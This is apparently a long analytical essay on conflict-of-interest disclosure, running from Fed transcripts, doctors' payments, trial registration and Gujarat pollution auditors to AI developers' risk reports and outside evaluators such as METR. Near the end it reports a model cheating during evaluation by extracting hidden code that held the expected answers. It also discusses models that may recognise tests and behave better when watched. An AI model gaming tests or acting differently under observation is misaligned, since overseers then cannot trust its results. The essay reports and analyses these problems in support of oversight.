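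The researchers used software to analyse what 19 members said in the four years before the change and the four years after. In the discussion of interest rates, the average member spoke 30% more words after 1993 but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members seemed to be reading from scripts. This simple comparison can mislead, though, because the economy changed over those years and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interruptions.

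Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers still have to build a reputation, so publication should affect them more. The table shows how much more newcomers changed than veterans with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before 1993.

| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
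| Statements made | no clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear difference | −52% |

Newcomers also covered a wider range of topics when they discussed the economy, which suggests that they had gathered more information. But when they discussed interest rates, they covered a narrower range and became slightly less likely to voice dissent, which suggests that they were conforming more.

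As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990 and found almost no significant effects. However, newcomers' extra use of numbers when discussing the economy was about as large around that false date as around the real one, although the estimate for the false date was too uncertain to be statistically significant. It is therefore weak evidence that they prepared better. Their use of numbers when discussing interest rates is stronger evidence, because it had, if anything, fallen around the false date.

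Hansen and colleagues compared the benefit with the harm by measuring how well the topics a newcomer raised predicted what others talked about later. After 1993, those topics became better predictors, and newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the measure. The researchers conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity, but they don't claim that it led to better decisions on interest rates. Their measure may also overstate newcomers' influence, because someone who sticks to the topics everyone else is discussing will seem to predict them.

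Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, doubt that deliberation suffered much. They counted the sentences containing words associated with reasoning at every meeting from 1978 to 2007. The share of such sentences rose from 14.3% before the change to 18.6% after it, but the rise began when Greenspan became chairman in 1987. After they controlled for the chairman and other factors, publication had no significant effect. This suggests that the style of discussion didn't suffer, but the measure can't show whether members withheld unpopular views, because they could still use plenty of reasoning words to defend popular ones.

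Iaryczower and colleagues come closest to asking whether the members' advice improved. They used a statistical model of how members choose between higher and lower rates to estimate how often each recommendation was right. Openness helped in recessions and hurt in booms, but it made correct recommendations more likely overall, mainly because members suppressed their own leanings to look competent and unbiased. Publication is supposed to have this effect when deciders have conflicts of interest. But nobody can observe directly which interest rate was right, so the result depends on the model's assumptions. The regional presidents also became more responsive to unemployment in their own districts, perhaps to please a local audience.

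Members could also have moved the real argument to informal meetings. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, show in theory why experts who want to hide their disagreements would meet informally first. If everyone attends the informal meeting, publishing the record of the formal one changes nothing. If only some attend, the decision may rest on less information than if the formal meeting had stayed secret. They consider the Fed's record broadly consistent with this. Greenspan visited governors in their offices before meetings, and disagreement fell most among the governors. But when Hansen and colleagues left the governors out of their analysis, their main results became stronger, so private conversations in Washington can't explain all of the change.

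The Bank of England found a way to keep some of the benefit of publishing with less of the harm. Its rate-setters argue freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, after eight years. The scanner panel could do the same, but a member with a tie to a hospital would then lobby on the first day, when his remarks would not be published.

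The prospect of publication acted as a deterrent at the Fed. Members changed how they spoke years before any outsider could read the new transcripts. None of these studies measured whether the public trusted the Fed more.

### Payments to doctors

Campbell and colleagues (2007) found that 94% of American doctors had some financial tie to industry, most often gifts such as meals. A law passed in 2010 requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report almost every payment of $10 or more to a doctor. Since September 2014, anyone has been able to look up a doctor's payments by name in a federal database called Open Payments. The law is an unusually pure case of conflict disclosure, because it doesn't stop companies from paying or doctors from accepting.

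Some states had already required companies to disclose payments, so researchers could compare them with states where disclosure was new. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) found that disclosure reduced the average monthly payment for a given drug to a given doctor by only about 2%. Payments rose significantly in 14% of these drug-doctor pairs, and the decline was smaller for doctors who had been paid the most. Chen and colleagues (2019) similarly found that in states that posted payments publicly, doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less afterwards, while those who had accepted more received more.

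Like the advisers who rejected a conflict in the dot task, the doctors who cut back had little to lose. A doctor who earns a large part of her income speaking for a drug company has much more reason to continue. Disclosure may also do her no harm, because few of her patients will look her up.

The evidence on prescribing comes mainly from Massachusetts, which introduced its own law in 2009. In *Let the Sunshine In* (2020), the same three researchers compared doctors in counties along the state's border with doctors just across it. After the law, the Massachusetts doctors prescribed fewer statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics. But the state restricted gifts and meals at the same time, so those restrictions, as well as the publicity, may explain part of the drop. An earlier version of the study found that prescriptions for generic drugs fell along with those for branded ones. If doctors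 had only been correcting a bias towards their sponsors' products, some patients should have switched to generics. The doctors may instead have become more cautious about prescribing in general, which would help patients who didn't need the drugs but harm those who did.

Patients seem to have made little use of the register. Pham-Kanter and colleagues (2017) surveyed 3,542 adults just before the federal data appeared and found that 65% had recently seen a doctor who took industry payments, but only 5% knew whether their own doctor did. The researchers surveyed 2,180 of the same people again two years later. Kanter and colleagues report in *Effect of the public disclosure of industry payments information on patients* (2019) that publication raised the share who knew such data existed by 9.6 percentage points, but did not measurably raise the share who knew whether their own doctor took payments.

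In *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (2019), Kanter and colleagues compared people in states where publishing industry payments to doctors was new with people in states that already did it. Publication was associated with lower trust in people's own doctors and in the medical profession. Trust also fell among patients whose doctors had taken no payments. Apparently people heard that doctors take money from drug companies and assumed this was true of all doctors.

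Some loss of trust may be warranted if patients had been too trusting before. But trust fell both in doctors who had received payments and in those who hadn't, so patients became more suspicious without becoming better at telling the two groups apart. The states with earlier laws may also have differed in other ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Telling patients directly may do less damage. In a randomised trial of about 1,900 patients at an American hospital system, Rose and colleagues sent some of them a letter about their doctor's industry ties before an appointment. The letters made patients more aware of the ties but did not change how much they trusted the doctor or whether they kept the appointment. Telling patients this way avoids the unfairness to doctors without ties, but patients whose doctors had a conflict did not act on what they learned.

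Publication therefore affected the public's trust, although few of the patients it was meant for read what was published. It also changed behaviour modestly, mostly where the stakes were small. Researchers have used the database heavily, which has improved detection, but finding that paid doctors prescribe more of a sponsor's drug doesn't show that any one prescription was wrong.

### Clinical trials

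A company that tests its own drug can mislead journal readers without falsifying any measurements. It can leave a disappointing trial unpublished, or measure ten outcomes and present the best one as the purpose of the trial.

Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their plans before a trial and their full results afterwards. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, covering 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for the same trials.

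| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA considered only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive. Selective publication also made the drugs look about a third more effective than they did in the FDA's data. Companies may not have caused all of this, since journals also prefer positive results and authors may never have submitted trials with other results.

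The FDA had the complete record, so it could make a sound decision about each drug, but doctors choosing between approved drugs could not. Outsiders found the discrepancy because they could get a second record that the companies had not written for the journals.

Registration is meant to give everyone a record of what a trial was designed to measure. Before a trial starts, researchers enter it in a public register and state its primary outcome, the one measure by which they will judge the treatment. The American register opened in 2000, leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005, and a 2007 law required many trials to post their results on the register.

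*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later.

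None of the earlier trials had registered its primary outcome in advance, and all the later ones had. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on an outcome other than the primary one. If their researchers had been free to present that outcome as primary, about half of the trials would again have looked successful. This is good evidence of how registration could have made the difference.

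This doesn't prove that registration caused the change, because registration began for all the trials at about the same time. Ordinary treatment for heart disease also improved over these decades, which makes it harder for a new drug to add anything. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations. The later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an active treatment instead of a placebo, and industry sponsorship made no difference to the results.

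The reporting of antidepressant trials may have improved too. When Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison in 2022 for four newer drugs, they found that journals had reported seven of 15 negative trials as negative, compared with three of 36 the first time. But of the other eight, six were still unpublished and two had been reported as positive.

A duty to publish also needs enforcement. Anderson and colleagues (2015) found that only 13% of trials covered by the 2007 law had posted results within a year of finishing. After the government clarified the rules, *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that of 4,209 trials due to report by September 2019, 41% had posted results on time and 64% had posted them at all. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the authorities had not imposed any. Companies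 complied more often than universities and hospitals, although companies have the more obvious financial stake. They may also have more staff to do the paperwork and more to fear from a regulator.

Even a complete register exposes switched outcomes only if someone compares it with the published article. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues did this for every trial that appeared in five leading medical journals over about six weeks. For 58 of the 67 trials, the article left out planned outcomes or added new ones without disclosure. The researchers wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. These journals had endorsed the rules against switching outcomes, and their editors could have checked the register.

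Registration clearly improved detection, because a reader can now find a switched outcome in an afternoon. It probably changed behaviour as well, if it accounts for even part of the drop that Kaplan and Irvin found. With a registered outcome, a reader can see exactly which claim has changed, whereas a disclosed payment to a doctor gives her reason to be suspicious without showing her what to correct. These studies did not measure the public's trust. If patients heard only that far fewer heart trials now succeed, they might trust medical research less even as it became more reliable.

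### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. Under the ordinary system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a high reading could expect to lose the client. AI developers that choose and pay their own evaluators create much the same incentive.

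For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system that differed in four ways, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
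2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers sent engineers to factories in both groups to check the auditors' reports against actual emissions. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). The true figure was 59%, so more than half of the factories that passed were over the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

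Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the factory had not hired them. So the false reports under the old system didn't come from incompetence or a few dishonest firms. The improvement was larger than the one independence brought in the invented example of what a pass is worth.

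The factories' average emissions then fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity and usually reserved these penalties for extreme cases. Gujarat is the only one of the four cases in which researchers directly measured the harm the system was meant to prevent and found that it had fallen.

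The Gujarat reform is also the most useful contrast with the other three cases, because it changed the conflict of interest instead of disclosing it. Fed members still had careers to think about after 1993, drug companies could still pay doctors, and sponsors still ran trials of their own products, so publication had to work by making people ashamed, careful or afraid of being caught. In Gujarat, the regulator already knew from its own rules who paid the auditors, and it received their results every year, so more disclosure of either kind would have added little. Once the factory could no longer choose or pay the auditor, a false reading earned the auditor nothing and carried some risk.

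The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the factories received them as a package. Repeating some of the measurements helps detect inaccurate audits, and might have helped even if the factories had still paid the auditors. The researchers also didn't test publishing the audits while leaving the payments unchanged, so they didn't compare independence with publication directly. But they randomised the auditors' incentives, which makes their evidence about cause and effect stronger than a comparison of trials before and after 2000.

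Inspecting the factories more often achieved less. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same researchers doubled the regulator's inspection rate for some factories and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's inspectors were already fairly good at picking out the worst offenders, so random visits found fewer of them.

The new audit system improved detection, which then improved the factories' behaviour because the regulator could punish violations. Nobody measured whether people living near the factories trusted the auditors more, and most of them would never have seen an audit. The important reader was the regulator, which now had much better reason to believe the audits. In 2015 it made random assignment of auditors part of its rules.

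## What AI developers publish about their own models

Factories in Gujarat had to hire someone else to measure their smoke, but an AI developer usually tests its own model and writes its own system card and risk report. Both documents are therefore closer to a drug company's report on its own trial than to an audit.

An interested party can still publish accurate findings, even when they reflect badly on it. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering the previous February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, highlights its disclosure that Anthropic had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content. The gap made the company's earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons look too low. Anthropic had little to gain by admitting this, so the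 admission is easier to believe than self-praise would be. But anyone who had relied on the earlier rating had been misled, even if the company had written it in good faith.

Figures that a company designs for itself are harder to interpret. Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research is done by its own model, Claude. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction, with people overseeing the work. Anthropic devised the scale, scored itself on it, and concedes that there is no standard method. Readers can follow the trend if the method stays the same, but they can't compare Anthropic with a rival. The company also reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research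 in one week of July went to safety, but outsiders can't tell whether that week was typical.

### Counting what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, with one point for each yes. Some questions cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Others cover the model's abilities and risks, or what happens after release, including who uses the model and how the company responds to misuse.

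| Edition | Companies scored | Average score out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

The averages are not strictly comparable. In 2023 the researchers looked only for information that was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and some disclosed information they had never published. In 2025 they changed many of the questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. The researchers still concluded that openness had declined, and that companies disclosed the least about training data, computing power and the effects of models after release.

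IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI fell in between. The researchers suggest that these five want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

A high score shows that a company has answered many questions, but not that its answers are true or its model safe. All points count equally, so a developer that disclosed its energy use, its data suppliers and much else, but left out one safety test with disastrous results, would hardly lose any points. The index is useful for identifying developers that disclose very little, but someone has to read the documents to check a particular safety claim.

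### What the documents leave out

Anka Reuel and colleagues, in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), examined 186 developers' reports on their own releases and 183 post-release evaluations to see how they covered matters such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had worsened over time on bias and environmental impact. Academics and nonprofits covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but they could not supply facts that only the developer had, such as where its training data came from.

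Developers published even less about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which an international group of researchers published in early 2026, covered 30 prominent agents. The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and nothing about third-party testing for 23. Some of those developers may have run good tests and kept the results to themselves, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

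Even a published result can mean little without the test conditions. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. A developer could accurately report either figure, so readers need to know how many attempts it allowed. They also need to know whether the safeguards were on, which tools the model had and how hard the testers tried to get it to succeed.

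The value of published test results also depends on whether the model could tell that it was being tested. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. The reviewers thought the evidence was generally presented clearly but found weak reasoning in several places. They disagreed with Anthropic most about the tests of whether the model had harmful aims. If the model recognised those tests and behaved better because of them, its good results would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in real work. Even if Anthropic reported every score correctly, readers might still not know whether this had happened.

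A model card can affect a release only if people read it beforehand. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most capable). xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August, so customers were already using both Gemini and Grok before anyone could find faults in their cards.

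Specialists complain of vagueness as well as omissions. Ajeya Cotra of METR regularly talks to researchers at AI companies who study their competitors' system cards and risk reports. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that these documents usually lack the practical detail that would make them most useful to such readers. She also considers the companies' claims about losing control of AI too vague to prove or disprove. This problem is more basic than bias, because even a competent, impartial reader can't find an error in a claim that doesn't commit the company to anything definite.

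Unpublished tests are the hardest omission to detect. Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished antidepressant trials because the FDA had a record of them all. The public has no such record of the tests an AI developer ran on a model, so outsiders usually can't tell how many are unpublished.

### What the law makes them publish

Until recently, developers in the United States published system cards voluntarily. In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and imposes most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including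 the results and how far third-party evaluators were involved.

SB 53 doesn't require AI developers to use an outside evaluator. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, written shortly before the legislature's final votes, reports that lawmakers had just removed a requirement for third-party audits. They had already dropped an earlier bill's provision making companies liable for catastrophic harm. The newsletter noted that, as a result, catching a company that broke its own safety policy would depend almost entirely on a whistleblower, though the published policy could later be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

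Developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish, or information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

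Developers report some of the most important information only to the state. Large developers must regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. An unreleased model that speeds up a company's research could therefore appear in a confidential summary long before the public hears of it.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. After negotiations over the text, its publication requirements closely resemble California's, and it allows similar redactions. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

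The European Union relies more on disclosure to regulators. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Many do this by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, they give the AI Office a full report on each model, but they have to publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. If officials read the full reports closely, the AI Office could play a role like the FDA's, but the public would have to trust the office's account of what the reports contain.

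In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cyberattacks. The group said that the company's published framework required safeguards at that level against a model acting on its own aims, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It told Fortune that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

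The Midas Project compared what OpenAI had promised with what OpenAI said it had done, much as Goldacre's team compared medical articles with registered plans. It needed no access to the company. But a registered trial outcome is usually one definite measurement, whereas OpenAI wrote its own framework and could say afterwards what it had meant. How much a duty to publish and follow a safety policy requires of a company therefore depends on the policy's wording.

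Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told Transformer he doubted that mandatory disclosures about biological risk would make the average American trust AI companies more. He added that the bill might be worth passing anyway. His doubt fits the experience with the register of doctors' payments, which didn't raise patients' trust.

### An argument that METR could fault

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. One fear is that such a model could help build its successor, which would build the next one even faster, leaving people less and less time to check each model.

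METR reviewed that part of the report and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and it objected to how the survey framed its questions. It had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It therefore thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

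A unanimous survey can miss disagreement when the sample is small. If a company surveys 20 employees chosen at random, all of them might say that the model can't replace a researcher. But even if about 14% of the whole staff disagreed, a sample of that size would still be unanimous about one time in twenty. If the dissenters are the few people who work with the model most closely, a simple count gives their opinions too little weight.

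METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. A single answer matters more in a small survey, and someone may leave a question blank because she is unsure. The mistake favoured the company's conclusion, but one mistake can't show whether the company's interest contributed to it.

The most important gap was in Anthropic's logic. Anthropic had argued that its models could not fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it, and this faster progress could contribute to the same danger. Even a perfect survey about full automation would not have answered that objection.

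METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report's evidence, but more evidence had appeared since Anthropic released the model. METR's own tests indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do such research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one of them. This later evidence is a reasonable basis for believing the conclusion now, but a reader who had accepted it on the February report's evidence alone would have been right partly by luck. The later evidence also can't justify the decision to release the model, because it wasn't available at the time.

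Because Anthropic had published its reasons, METR could say exactly where they fell short. If Anthropic had published only the words "very low", a critic could have disagreed but could not have disputed a particular step in the reasoning. An outsider with only the public report could have raised the objection about partial automation, but would probably have found it harder to spot the miscounted answer. METR had also seen unpublished material.

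METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also led to changes. METR published one version that reviewed the report as first received and another that covered the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommended that people read the first, so that the revisions would not hide the original faults. The updated version kept the central finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

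### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, partial automation had become the main issue. Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to achieve two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, before reaching this threshold, the company plans to make its models much harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) In its August report, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

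The company therefore had a stake in where it placed itself relative to the threshold. Admitting that it had crossed the threshold would have invited questions about whether those safeguards were ready. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, in what could be the largest such sale ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and some investors might have welcomed news of faster progress.

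*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares how two versions of a report described the effect of AI on Anthropic's research. One version was public, and the other was a fuller, private one that METR saw.

| Version | How much AI had sped up research, according to Brinsa |
| --- | --- |
| Public | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private | By slightly less than 2 on Anthropic's central estimate, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

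Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), an article from the day of publication, reported the public claim in similar terms, saying that AI had made research significantly faster but that Anthropic did not believe it had doubled the speed.

The public wording was consistent with the company's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

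Suppose a company's estimate is 1.97 and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, a margin invented for illustration. The chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 46%. For a second company with an estimate of 1.5 and the same margin of error, the chance is about 5%. Both could honestly write "not yet by a factor of 2", although the first should be preparing its safeguards immediately. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower the 46% somewhat, but it also wrote "it seems plausible", which suggests that the chance was not negligible.

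In Crawford and Sobel's model, the biased expert could credibly say only whether the true value was above or below a threshold. Anthropic publicly told readers little more than that, even though it had a more precise estimate. Leaving out its uncertainty may also have made the claim more persuasive, as leaving out uncertainty did for the answers in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR called the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high. According to NDTV, METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates the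 level of acceleration that was occurring".

Readers of the public report could have asked for the estimate and its margin of error, and could have objected that "less than two" was vague when the threshold was two. But they could not have known that the private report said something different. METR needed both versions and the company's internal data to discover the difference. In February, METR had mostly criticized reasoning that Anthropic had explained, whereas the problem in August was information the company had omitted.

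The public learned about the problem late. METR published its review almost twelve weeks after the report appeared and sixteen weeks after the date of the models it covered. By then Anthropic had moved on to newer models. On the same day as the review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how fast the company's research was moving. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra wrote after reading the study that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Her remark drew on evidence up to October, so it doesn't settle whether the July models had crossed the threshold.

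METR had less access to internal data when it reviewed another part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report, and the reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. In the separate study of research speed, METR saw far more internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Two cases can't establish that greater access leads to more redaction, but there is an obvious reason to expect it. Reviewers who see only an argument can publish their criticism without revealing much, while those who see the data learn more that the company wants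 to keep secret.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of a risk report. It had not requested one for the August report when the blogger thezvi wrote about that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he thought it should do so next time. He also found that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points but left its conclusions unchanged.

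### Anthropic's answer

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied to METR on the day it published. In his post, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He pointed out that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, and he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy.

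McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He justified them by saying that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could also show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

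Only the second reason appeals to the public's interest. It is a serious reason, because if AI progress is already dangerously fast, publishing a method for speeding it up could do real harm. But the same redaction can protect both the public and the company's lead over its rivals, so outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction. Neither reason fully explains the wording of the August report. Writing "close to two, and possibly above it" would have revealed how fast Anthropic's research was moving, but not how the company had achieved that speed. In his post, McCandlish defended the redactions without discussing that wording.

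Cotra proposes "evidence transparency", in which evaluators publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Other scientists would still have to trust them not to lie, but could judge what the evidence meant. They could also see which evaluators do careful work, so companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Scientists would judge Cotra's own employer in the same way. She accepts that evaluators have limited time and that some redactions are necessary to protect companies' intellectual property.

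She and McCandlish both expect competitors to read whatever is published, but she sees this as partly a benefit. Companies rarely share details with one another in private, so publication is the main way they learn how others monitor their models or train them to behave well. She is probably right that wider reading of that kind of information would help. Useful information is harder to separate from dangerous information when the question is how fast AI is improving itself, because the best evidence that research has sped up may also show how to speed it up.

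## Outside evaluators of AI companies

METR could find faults in Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic let it read them. The value of an outside evaluation depends on who chose and paid the evaluator, what the evaluator saw, who could cut the text, and what readers learned about these arrangements. The evaluations of 2025 and 2026 differed widely on all four points.

### The funder behind FrontierMath

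In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The following month OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's support for the work in its paper until then, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. In January 2025, after a contractor complained online, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have been more open with them. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3.

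OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch was preparing a further set that OpenAI would not see. Nobody produced evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But most people who read about the 25% score in December didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the exam and had access to most of it. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. The lower score doesn't prove the first was inflated, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model with more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed.

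Disclosing the conflict would have had almost no downside for Epoch, and it would have given readers a reason to wait for a test on problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch couldn't disclose it because it had signed away the right. An evaluator can therefore keep a promise to be open about its funding only if its contracts allow it.

### Permission to publish

METR takes no fee from the companies it evaluates, but its *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among those that have given it access and free tokens, the units companies use to measure use of their models. METR needs the companies' permission to see anything unreleased, and that permission has usually come with conditions.

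METR left some of what it had learned from OpenAI out of its 2025 report on GPT-5. When a reader asked about this, Sato, of METR, listed what was missing: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He wrote that none of it had affected the conclusions. Readers couldn't check this, but they at least knew what kind of material had been left out.

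In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. At the top of its post, METR told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. METR explained in a footnote that both sides had informally understood the review to be about confidentiality, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

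The warning mattered because the test was largely inconclusive. METR was trying to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer.

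| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Counted as failure | about 11 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond its competitors partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. So on the point that mattered most for safety, the outside evaluation relied to some extent on the company's own results. METR disclosed this in the post, so a careful reader could give the conclusion less weight.

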